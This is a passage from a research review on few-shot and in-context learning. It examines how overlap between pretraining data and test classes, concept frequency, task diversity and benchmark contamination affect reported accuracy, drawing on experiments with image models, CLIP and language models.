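The in-domain advantage was only 2 to 3 points on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, two of the most common benchmarks in the field. That seems to contradict the claim that the standard protocol greatly inflates scores. But pretraining of any kind helped little on these two targets. The gap was 20% of the in-domain gain on miniImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-FS, not very far below the 29% for all eight datasets together. (In 20-way tests, out-of-domain pretraining even lowered accuracy on photographs.)

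The gains were probably small because of the set-up. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every picture to 40 × 40 pixels so that the same network could process all eight datasets, and pretrained for only 4,000 episodes. A photograph of a ferret loses much more detail at that size than a handwritten letter. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be for modern networks with full-size photographs. But it isolates the effect of the data, because the architecture, image size and length of training stayed the same.

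The ten datasets of an older benchmark, *Meta-Dataset* (2019), provide evidence from larger images. Its designers split ImageNet by meaning instead of at random, so that no carnivore or man-made device appeared among the training classes. They trained several few-shot methods on ImageNet alone, and then on eight of the ten datasets together, always testing on classes left out of training. Traffic signs and MSCOCO (everyday scenes) served only for testing. These are the accuracies of Prototypical Networks, in per cent:

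| Target | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on eight datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 60.0 | 79.6 | +19.6 |
| Aircraft | 53.1 | 71.1 | +18.0 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 49.0 | 64.9 | +15.9 |
| Flowers | 85.3 | 86.9 | +1.6 |
| Fungi | 39.7 | 40.3 | +0.6 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 65.2 | −1.4 |
| Birds | 68.8 | 67.0 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | 50.5 | 44.5 | −6.0 |
| Traffic signs (test only) | 47.1 | 46.5 | −0.6 |
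| MSCOCO (test only) | 41.0 | 39.9 | −1.1 |

The large gains on Omniglot, aircraft and sketches came from adding training classes from those same datasets or similar ones. More varied training does not explain the gains, since it didn't help on the two datasets kept for testing. Some other methods did improve on traffic signs, though, so this control isn't perfect. Adding classes of other birds did not improve accuracy on birds, perhaps because ImageNet already has dozens of bird classes. But the extra classes may have helped in a way the comparison hides. Training drew equally on all eight datasets, which cut ImageNet's share to an eighth and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 6 points, and a similar loss on birds could have cancelled a gain from the added classes.

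Pretraining on ImageNet also gave models an advantage on ImageNet-like targets, which persisted through further training in episodes, even on all eight datasets. The designers chose the settings by accuracy on ImageNet alone, which may have strengthened this advantage.

### When the test classes were in pretraining

So far the test classes have been new to the network, even if their domain was not. That changed when researchers began using networks pretrained on all of ImageNet. The problem of test classes appearing in the pretraining data first attracted attention in zero-shot learning, where a model must recognise a class from a description, such as a list of an animal's features, without any labelled pictures of it.

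*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) compared the test classes of four popular benchmarks with the 1,000 ImageNet classes that nearly everyone had used to train their feature extractors. ImageNet included 6 of the 10 supposedly unseen classes in an animal benchmark, among them the chimpanzee, the giant panda and the leopard, and 7 of 12 in a benchmark of mixed objects. The overlap was much smaller for scenes (6 of 72) and birds (1 of 50). The paper proposed new splits with none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the test set.

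Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2017), in *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, report that every method did significantly worse on the new splits, and found the same with their own. They still gave their results on the old splits, including 85.8% on the animals, but called them inconclusive as evidence of zero-shot learning. Some of the drop may instead come from the different test classes in the new splits, which could be harder to tell apart, just as Vinyals and colleagues' test on dogs was harder than their test on random classes.

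Checking for identical names also misses much of the overlap between pretraining and test classes. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) therefore removed every action whose name or appearance was very similar to a pretraining class. *Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Kinetics, a dataset of human actions in videos. Its test classes include "riding elephant" and "playing drums", while ImageNet has classes for Indian elephants and drums. A network pretrained on ImageNet can recognise "riding elephant" by finding the elephant, without learning anything about riding.

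Zhu and colleagues measured how much ImageNet pretraining raised few-shot scores on Kinetics. In 5-way 1-shot tests, their best method reached 74.6% accuracy with ImageNet pretraining and 46.2% without it. A network pretrained with MoCo, which uses ImageNet's images but not its labels, reached 65.8%. Because MoCo matches or beats pretraining with labels on several other tasks, Zhu and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference partly to ImageNet's labels for classes related to those in the test.

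That is plausible but indirect. MoCo was trained on the same elephant images, so the comparison changes the labels and the training method without removing any class. Labels may also help with actions that have no counterpart in ImageNet. Results on a second dataset in the same paper, Something-Something V2, also support this. Its classes describe movements of unnamed objects, so recognising the object is less useful, and ImageNet pretraining added 10 points instead of 28. But this dataset also has ten times as many training videos as the Kinetics benchmark, which by itself makes pretraining less important.

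More training data from the same domain could partly make up for the lack of ImageNet pretraining. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of Kinetics training videos from 6,400 to about 49,000 and kept the classes the same, few-shot accuracy without ImageNet rose from 46.2% to 58.3%. Even without ImageNet, then, a network's few-shot score depends heavily on how many videos of other actions it was trained on.

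### Is class overlap harmless?

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) defend the use of outside data. They pretrained a small transformer on ImageNet without labels, then trained it in episodes on miniImageNet's training classes. It scored 98.0% in 5-way 5-shot tests, and 49.1% without the ImageNet stage. The ImageNet images include miniImageNet's test classes. They accept that this overlap breaks the definition of few-shot learning as a test of meta-learning, in which an algorithm uses other tasks to learn how to learn. But they argue that the overlap doesn't matter when the aim is to measure how quickly one can build a classifier from very few labels, and that it is almost unavoidable with large pretraining datasets.

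The two sides are arguing about different claims. Hu and colleagues defend the claim that the model does the task well from a few examples. Zhu and colleagues and the critics in zero-shot learning question whether it learned the class from those examples, and Galan-Cuenca and colleagues question whether it would do as well in an unfamiliar domain. A benchmark whose classes overlap with the pretraining data can support the first claim and still be poor evidence for the other two.

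Hu and colleagues' own results show the limits of the practical claim. They tested the network trained on ImageNet and miniImageNet on four datasets less similar to its training data, again with five classes and five examples of each. It classified 93.0% of crop disease images correctly, 86.0% of satellite images, 50.1% of skin lesions and 27.3% of chest X-rays. Guessing would give 20%. Fifty examples per class raised the X-ray score only to 41.4%. Unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason, since chest X-rays are hard to classify anyway. Still, these scores could not have been predicted from the 98.0% on miniImageNet.

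Newer models may not even need examples to do well on miniImageNet. Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, gave CLIP the names of the five classes in each episode and no labelled pictures. Its accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 75.1% when it had one labelled picture per class and no names, and 96.7% when it had five. Adding pictures to the names lowered accuracy slightly. On Omniglot, whose classes have names such as "Tagalog character 1", the names alone gave 6.5% and the pictures 69.0%.

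Ferragu and colleagues also considered whether CLIP's training data had included the benchmarks' own images. They saw no noticeable difference, since CLIP set new records both on four datasets without known duplicates and on three where duplicates were possible. This comparison is crude, and it only addresses duplicates. Even without them, CLIP had surely seen other pictures of dogs, birds and ships.

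### Removing the test classes

Removing the test classes from the pretraining dataset and training again directly tests the effect of class overlap. Wen and Brbić (2024) did this with a ResNet-50 in *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* and found almost no effect. Their target dataset had 31 kinds of office objects. They trained one network on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that matched the unseen objects. For desk chairs, for example, they removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. Accuracy on the unseen objects was 56.4% with the full dataset and 55.8% without those classes. The second network also saw fewer images overall, so even the 0.6-point difference may not be due to the overlap.

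The method received labelled pictures of some objects and many unlabelled pictures, and had to sort the unlabelled ones into known and new categories. This differs from few-shot classification, but both tasks depend on whether the representation separates classes that nobody has labelled. The result also fits the in-domain findings, because ImageNet still contained hundreds of other man-made objects after the removal, so the network was still trained on the same domain. On this evidence, having seen the exact classes matters less than having seen many similar things.

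Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Retraining CLIP without certain classes was not possible, because its training data are private and the cost would be enormous. They made it forget the classes instead. For each weight, they estimated how strongly it affected the model's answers on the classes to forget (F_forget) and on other images (F_keep). If F_forget was more than a set multiple of F_keep, they multiplied the weight by

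β = min(c · F_keep / F_forget, 1)

where c is a constant that controls the strength of the change. A weight that matters only for the forgotten classes shrinks almost to zero, while one that matters for everything stays as it was. Afterwards, CLIP could hardly recognise any of the target classes from their names, though its accuracy on other datasets barely changed.

Kravets and colleagues then applied 13 published few-shot methods to the altered model, on seven datasets with 1 to 16 examples per class. Average accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. The accuracy of CoOp, which freezes CLIP and learns only a prompt to put around the class names, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Even with 16 examples, none of the methods got above 31%. So on the ordinary benchmarks, these methods had mainly made better use of what CLIP had already learned about the classes.

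Several differences could explain why Wen and Brbić saw so little effect. Kravets and colleagues removed all the classes of a target dataset at once. For a dataset of car models, this removes much of the domain rather than just a few classes. Most of the 13 methods also rely on the link between class names and images, which forgetting destroys, and they leave the rest of CLIP largely frozen. Forgetting may also damage features that a model trained without those classes would have learned from other images.

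To check for such damage, Kravets and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet with and without certain classes. Few-shot accuracy followed a similar trend in the models trained without the classes and in those that had unlearned them. This is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size, because models trained only on ImageNet have learned far less than the original CLIP.

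Their own method, which changes the model both internally and near its output, reached 32.7% with one example per class and 76.9% with 16, averaged over the seven datasets. So a few examples can produce a good classifier for classes that the model can no longer identify without them. It is less certain that the model learned those classes from the examples. The forgetting procedure shrinks weights without retraining the model, and some of CLIP's information about the classes may have survived in a form that 16 examples could restore.

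## How do models do on concepts that were rare or absent in pretraining?

Models usually do worse on concepts that were rare in pretraining. In image models from 2024 and earlier, accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times it appeared in the pretraining data. Small language models fine-tuned on arithmetic without the digit zero could not handle zero, but they learned it fairly quickly once the training data included some examples. Experiments with synthetic tasks suggest that a model can learn from a prompt some tasks that were absent from its pretraining data, provided that the data were varied enough and the new task has the same basic form as the pretraining tasks.

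### Counting concepts in image datasets

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of image-caption pairs, the largest with about 400 million pairs. The concepts came from 27 test sets and included objects, scenes and actions such as "brushing teeth". A pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. They searched the captions with an index of words and the images with RAM++, a model that tags images from a list of concepts. Checking both was worthwhile because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

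They compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models, which classified test images from the class names alone. In every combination of model and dataset, average accuracy followed roughly the same kind of relation:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of pretraining pairs with the concept, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. Any tenfold increase in n adds b points of accuracy. If b is 10 and a concept has 1,000 pairs, the first 10-point gain takes 9,000 more pairs, the next 90,000, and the one after that 900,000. Equal gains in accuracy therefore require exponentially more data. Image search and 24 image generators showed similar trends.

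The relation describes averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so a single concept may lie far from the line. It also compares different concepts within a dataset. Udandarao and colleagues did not retrain a model with ten times as many pictures of one concept, so the number of pictures needed to improve performance on a particular concept could differ from the formula's prediction.

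Common concepts are more likely to have pretraining images that closely resemble the test images, which could by itself explain why accuracy rises with concept frequency. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a LAION dataset of 200 million, and analysed models trained on the rest. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency, so close matches evidently raise scores but don't account for the trend.

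The trend also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts, so it is less likely to come from a peculiarity of web data. However, the synthetic pictures of rare concepts may have been less accurate as well as fewer, since the image generators that Udandarao and colleagues tested often drew rare concepts wrongly.

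More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in each dataset, with correlations between the datasets' concept counts of 0.63 to 0.97. Switching to another web dataset may therefore do little to improve performance on a rare concept, even if the new dataset is much larger and filtered differently.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower on this test than on ImageNet. Rarity is probably not the only reason, because a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from similar birds anyway. The gap narrowed in larger models, where each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

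All these classification tests relied on class names. CLIP's results on fungi showed that a rare name can lower accuracy even when the image encoder can partly distinguish the class, so a few labelled images might recover some of the loss. Frequency in the pretraining data is therefore a better guide to zero-shot accuracy than to few-shot accuracy.

### Common and rare numbers in few-shot arithmetic

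Frequency also predicted how well older language models used examples in a prompt. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on sums and conversions of time units. Its pretraining dataset, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurred or, for time units, how often the number and the unit occurred close together. They measured the difference in accuracy between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth.

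| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 3.1% | 14.1 | 11.0% | 39.6 |
| Addition written as "#" | 7.8% | 18.1 | 26.2% | 38.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4% | 58.0 | 42.8% | 80.1 |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 | 100.0% | 0.0 |

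A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means that accuracy was at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rarest. But even the rarest numbers occurred millions of times, because the test used only numbers below 100 that were among the 200 most frequent.

In the "#" tasks, the model had to work out from the examples whether the symbol meant multiplication or addition. More examples raised accuracy, but mainly for common numbers, so the gap between common and rare numbers grew. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model was matching patterns from pretraining instead of inferring the operation. Some growth was inevitable, though, because the gap can't be large when nearly all the answers are wrong.

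Converting decades to years, however, only required the model to add a zero to the end of the number. With eight examples, it was right 99.6% of the time, with no gap between frequent and rare numbers. So the effect of frequency can disappear if the rule is simple enough for the model to apply to every number.

GPT-J is small and old, but newer models with public pretraining data allow related tests. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) examined 199 associations between a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow, in Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models from 2025. They measured how much more often the two terms share a document than they would by chance, and compared this with how well each model used the associations. The correlation was −0.08 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model and 0.09 for the 32-billion-weight one, but neither was statistically significant. For the largest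 Pythia model, the correlation was 0.13, which was significant but weak.

These results don't overturn the earlier ones. The measure is different from raw frequency, since even a rare pair of words can share documents much more often than chance predicts. The test also required more than stating a fact. For example, a model should consider "fast" more likely after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are", and less likely after "airplanes with broken engines are". Counting occurrences may predict whether a model knows a fact but not whether it can adjust that fact to the context.

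### Why a frequency effect is not proof of memorisation

A model has memorised an answer if it is right only because that particular item was in its training data. Any learner that improves with practice will do better on concepts it has seen more often, whether or not it memorises. A doctor who has treated 500 patients with measles and five with scurvy will probably be better at diagnosing measles than scurvy in a new patient, without having memorised the earlier cases. The image experiment fits this explanation, since the trend remained after the pretraining images most similar to the test images were removed.

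Numbers that are common in pretraining data may also be easier to multiply, because they tend to be small or round. For example, 10 × 37 is easier than 23 × 37 even for someone who has memorised neither. GPT-J scored more than 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. The two numbers are nearly the same size, but 24 is a multiple of many small numbers and 23 is prime. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that such factors might explain part of the gap between common and rare numbers.

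One of their results does point towards memorisation. When they ranked problems by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within a few words of each other, the gap in multiplication with two examples rose from 77.6 to 89.9 points. A model that had stored pairs of numbers would behave this way. But a number and its answer probably also appear together more often for easy products, such as 10 × 10 = 100, than for hard ones.

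The effect of frequency may also be temporary. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* trained language models with 124 million weights on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models chose whichever entity was more frequent. Later they chose by position in the prompt, and eventually they chose the correct answer. A test early in training would have found a strong effect of frequency, even though the models later learned the task.

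### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could work out a concept they had removed from its training data. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model (124 million weights) on web text without arithmetic. They converted most numbers to words and discarded texts that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", but kept common date and time formats. The word "zero" could still occur, so the filter did not remove the idea of nothing.

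They then trained the model on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with the digits 1 to 9, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The test problems either contained zero, as in 2 + 6 + 0, or had zero as the answer, as in 3 − 3.

The model failed to generalise to problems containing zero, and so did a model of the same size without language pretraining. Their accuracy on these problems did not improve, even as their accuracy on new problems without zero rose and levelled off.

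Zeng and colleagues then included between 1 and 1,024 problems with zero among the 10,000. The pretrained model's accuracy on the test problems was above 60% with 64 of them and above 90% with 1,024. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than the other model to reach the same accuracy.

The examples were part of the training data, so this isn't few-shot learning from a prompt. Training ran for 25,000 steps of 64 problems each, so each problem appeared about 160 times.

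The pretraining text had no arithmetic in it, so the benefit must have come from something more general. Zeng and colleagues suggest that language supports the learning of new mathematical concepts. Alternatively, the pretrained weights may simply have been a better starting point for learning any sequence of symbols. Pretraining a third model on sequences without language would help separate the two explanations.

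When Zeng and colleagues withheld each digit other than zero in turn, the pretrained model also did poorly on nine, and it did best on the middle digits. In base 8, where seven is the highest digit, zero and seven were the hardest. The model's internal vectors for the middle digits resembled those of more neighbouring digits than the vectors for the end digits did, so the model could probably interpolate between neighbours but not extrapolate beyond them.

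Zeng and colleagues also pretrained a model on unfiltered text, which included zero, and it failed on problems with zero too. Two open models with a billion weights, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, also failed, although their pretraining data certainly contained zero many times. For these two models, Zeng and colleagues replaced every digit and operator with a new symbol, which the models had to connect with what they had learned in pretraining. Their failure suggests that the difficulty was partly in making that connection and not just in lacking the concept. In these experiments, the problems used for arithmetic training mattered more than whether zero had appeared in pretraining.

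### Different ways of describing an invented category

The open-model results in *LECAT* could not separate the effects of how often a text mentions something and how it does so. Mun and colleagues therefore trained a language model with 68 million weights from scratch on simple stories and inserted text about two invented categories, the poor "valins" and the fast "pezzdens". One in every hundred training samples contained this text, but its form varied between versions of the model.

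A model trained on plain statements such as "the pezzdens are fast" learned the basic association well. In 90% of cases, it gave "fast" a probability after the category name alone that was about equal to or higher than the probability after a description with an irrelevant detail. But a detail that should have strengthened the association raised the probability of "fast" in only 3% of cases. For a model trained on text that explained why the feature was present or absent, these figures were 35% and 62%. A model trained mainly on exceptions, such as a slow pezzden, largely lost the basic association, scoring 17% on the first measure.

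Mixing all the forms gave the best average across the test's four comparisons, but it was only 51%. Ordering each pair at random would give about 50%, so even this model had not learned to use the categories reliably. The contrast between the versions is more informative because they all had the same rate of insertion, so counting how often "pezzdens" appeared could not have predicted what the model had learned about them. The same problem could affect any study that counts concepts in a pretraining dataset.

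### Learning functions from a prompt

It is hard to say exactly which tasks a natural-text pretraining dataset contains, so several groups have pretrained small transformers only on synthetic functions. Each training sequence lists inputs and outputs of one function, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the model learns to predict the next output. In the test, the model sees examples of a new function in the prompt and predicts the output for another input.

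Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, all the functions were linear in 20 variables, but half depended on every variable and half on only two. Given 16 examples of a new function from either half, the model predicted its values about as well as a model trained on that half alone, so it evidently inferred the family from the prompt. A model trained on only one half did poorly on the other, although both contain only linear functions.

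Another model was pretrained on straight lines and sine waves. It could continue either from a few points, but its predictions became erratic when the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. When either the line or the wave clearly dominated the sum, the model did reasonably well by treating the function as one of the families from pretraining. It handled waves with frequencies that were uncommon in pretraining but failed on frequencies far beyond the pretraining range. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on a general ability to learn.

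### How many tasks does it take?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of different tasks in pretraining can determine whether a transformer learns new ones. Each task was a linear function y = w · x plus noise, with its own vector w and an input x with eight coordinates. The paper varied M, the number of vectors w in pretraining, and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors.

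The first knows only the M pretraining tasks. It estimates w by averaging them, with a weight for each task w⁽ⁱ⁾ that depends on how well it fits the examples in the prompt:

weight of w⁽ⁱ⁾ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise. If this predictor knew only y = 2x and y = 3x, it would respond to examples of y = 5x by settling on 3x, no matter how many it received. The second predictor, ridge regression, assumes that w could be any vector and calculates it from the examples:

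w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With enough examples, this method would get close to 5x.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of pretraining tasks increased, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with around 32,000, they were nearly as good on new tasks as those of the best possible method.

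The change also appeared when Raventós and colleagues trained the model on more sequences without adding tasks. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra data made the transformer more like the predictor based only on the pretraining tasks. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it made the transformer more like ridge regression. More data can therefore make a model worse at new tasks if the data cover too few tasks.

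Above the threshold, the transformer did worse on its pretraining tasks than it could have by memorizing them. It learned a more general method, even though training rewarded only accuracy on those tasks. The number of pretraining tasks needed for this roughly doubled each time the number of coordinates doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The space of possible tasks grows far faster, so the pretraining tasks can't have included one close to every new task.

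Later work supports this general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in several settings, including one about drawing balls from urns. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analysed this change mathematically for a simplified transformer.

### Tasks from a region that pretraining left out

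Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones, so only the individual tasks were unfamiliar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of pretraining. Their task vectors w had length 1, so they lay on the surface of a sphere, and the pretraining tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it.

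With angles below about 120°, the model did well on new tasks inside the cap but got worse outside it. Above 120°, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the outputs or replacing the numerical outputs with two classes raised the threshold to about 135°.

These thresholds correspond to more coverage than the angles may suggest. A cap of 120° covers 75% of a sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. The model generalised to tasks well outside the cap, since a task 175° from the pole is 55° from the nearest pretraining task. But it generalised fully only after pretraining on most of the possible directions. Changing the number of dimensions or layers did not noticeably move the threshold.

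With only a few examples in the prompt, models trained on small caps did better on tasks inside those caps than ordinary least squares, a standard general method for fitting linear functions. A narrow pretraining dataset can thus improve a model's few-shot learning on familiar tasks while worsening it on others.

The type of task may explain why these results differ from Yadlowsky and colleagues' failures. Goddard and colleagues point out that all their tasks were linear, so the relation between the examples and the correct prediction stayed the same outside the cap. A sum of a line and a wave requires a different rule. The variety of families may matter too. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained their model on endless different lines and waves but only two families, which may not have required it to learn how to combine families. None of these experiments increased the number of families from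 two to thousands, as Raventós and colleagues did with individual tasks.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also found that varied pretraining tasks can make a model generalise to tasks that had no chance of appearing in training. Its theory covers a simplified setting, but experiments with transformers like GPT-2 gave similar results.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

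These experiments show that the same kind of network can either fall back on old tasks or learn new ones from the prompt, depending on its pretraining data. So we can't tell from the transformer design alone which of the two a large language model does. Large models are also trained on text covering a vast range of tasks, which could put them well above a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found.

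Applying the threshold to a real model is difficult because there is no agreed way to divide web text into tasks and count them. Raventós and colleagues raise the possibility that many language tasks unlike the pretraining text might still be learnable from a prompt. The threshold can also depend on model size. A smaller version of their transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more. Widening their main model further had no effect, so we can't tell from these results what would happen with billions of weights.

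Language may also differ from numerical functions in important ways. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model that represented numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but it hardly learned the task. They also note that it isn't clear what a family of functions, or a combination of two families, would be in language. A question about French law written in rhyme might combine two familiar skills, or it might be a familiar task in itself. Unless we know which, we can learn little from a correct answer about whether the model has gone beyond its pretraining data.

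## Have language models already seen the tasks in few-shot tests?

Language models have probably already seen the tasks in many standard few-shot tests. They learn from a large part of the web, which contains labelled datasets, and some developers add questions and answers in the format of popular tests. A 2023 study found that the models of the time rarely beat a trivial guess on tasks newer than their training data. Models from 2025 and 2026 mostly do as well on new questions as on old ones, but they may have seen the same kinds of task in training. AI systems have also solved problems whose solutions nobody had written down. They can't have simply recalled those solutions, but they may have trained on many similar problems.

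### Seen questions and seen tasks

Some contamination involves the test items themselves. Niu et al. cite a report of contamination levels from 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks.

Task contamination occurs when a model's training data includes labelled examples of the task it is later tested on, even if the test examples themselves are absent. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a fifth for the model to label. If the training data included 60,000 other labelled reviews, the fifth can still be new to the model, and the model's accuracy may hold for other new reviews. But it has learned the task from 60,004 examples instead of four, so the test is no longer few-shot.

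Such examples need not come from a dataset. A website where people rate films with stars and explain why supplies millions of them.

### Datasets older and newer than the model

In *Task Contamination*, first posted in December 2023, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested for this by comparing the dates of datasets with the dates of models' training data. A model is less likely to have seen labelled examples of a task if the dataset appeared after developers had collected the model's training data. They tested five versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including GPT-J, LLaMA and Vicuna. The 16 classification datasets dated from 2009 to 2023. The older tasks included judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the newer ones included spotting metaphors in headlines.

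They counted how often a model beat the majority-class guess, which always gives the most common label. If 60% of a dataset's answers are "yes", always guessing "yes" is right 60% of the time and requires no understanding of the task.

The 12 models and 16 datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 pairs the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in 56 it was newer. Models beat the majority guess significantly more often on the older datasets, both with a few examples in the prompt and with none.

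Going by the dates, half of the 56 newer pairs in the pooled comparison involve the four models with the oldest training data, compared with only about a quarter of the older pairs. Those models were probably weaker, which would lower the results on newer datasets even without contamination. But the difference was still significant when Li and Flanigan compared older and newer datasets within each model.

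They also found that between two successive versions of GPT-3, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on those from after. This result is harder to explain by general ability, because a model that had simply become better at learning from examples should have improved on both.

### Were the newer tasks harder?

Li and Flanigan left out two datasets known to be hard for language models and checked how well smaller models did after ordinary fine-tuning on each of the others. Release year explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.001), so the newer tasks were not harder for a model with plenty of labelled data.

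The newer datasets may still have been harder to learn from a prompt. Researchers first made datasets for the obvious tasks, such as telling praise from complaint, which a few examples are enough to convey. In one of the newer datasets, the task is to judge whether statements about monetary policy point towards higher or lower interest rates. A model can learn from thousands of examples where the dataset's makers drew the line, but even a person might not be able to work it out from four. Fine-tuning accuracy doesn't measure this difficulty.

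A test's release date can also be misleading, because the test may contain much older data. *DCR* (2025) examined LIAR2, a six-way fake-news detection test from 2024 with data going back to 2007, and found that one version of Qwen2.5 already showed considerable signs of contamination. Even models deliberately trained on the test data barely reached 45–50% accuracy, so low scores on a recent dataset don't rule out contamination.

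### Finding the examples

Li and Flanigan searched directly for task examples in the fine-tuning data of two models, Alpaca and Vicuna, which are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on small collections of instructions and answers. In five cases, they found between 4 and 33 examples of a tested task, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 7 to 15 points higher than LLaMA's. In the 18 cases where they found no examples, accuracy rose in only 4. This is fairly good evidence that a few dozen examples in the training data can raise a score, although three of the five cases are closely related tasks about whether one sentence supports another.

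Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples of each task. The first GPT-3 version that could follow instructions did so for 3 of the 16 datasets, the next for 7, and the last two versions for 13 each. They treat this as evidence of contamination, but they did not require the output to match a real example. A capable model could perhaps invent a suitable example of a task it had never seen, so the count may have risen partly because the models became more capable. The method also missed real contamination in Alpaca, which produced no examples of the two tasks that had examples in its fine-tuning data.

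(For Spider, a task of turning questions into database queries, they used a form of membership inference, and found that the models that reproduced more of the dataset's own queries also scored higher.)

They removed five of the 56 newer pairs because the model could produce examples of the task. In the remaining 51, which showed no sign of contamination, only one model beat the majority guess by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt.

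This is a serious problem for the claim that those models learned new tasks from a few examples, but it is much weaker evidence about better models. More than half of the 51 pairs involve the four models with the oldest training data, while the three newest GPT models account for only seven. The filter removed five pairs, all from those three GPT models. If the ability to produce examples partly reflects general ability, the filter may have removed some of the cases most likely to show real few-shot learning. But three of the removed pairs concern monetary policy, and contamination is a real possibility there. The makers of that dataset had tried it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs for training.

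### Practice with the format of a test

Models can also benefit from practice that contains neither the test items nor the test's subject matter. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five solved examples in each prompt. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models with the same amount of pretraining computation. Around that time, developers had begun to report adding instructions, questions and answers to their pretraining data.

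Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems, and the newer models' lead disappeared. That much training might have evened out other differences too, but a second experiment makes the explanation more convincing. For MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers, instead of having it pick a lettered answer. The newer models no longer had a significant lead. On two other tests that normally use this second method, the lead appeared only after the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice.

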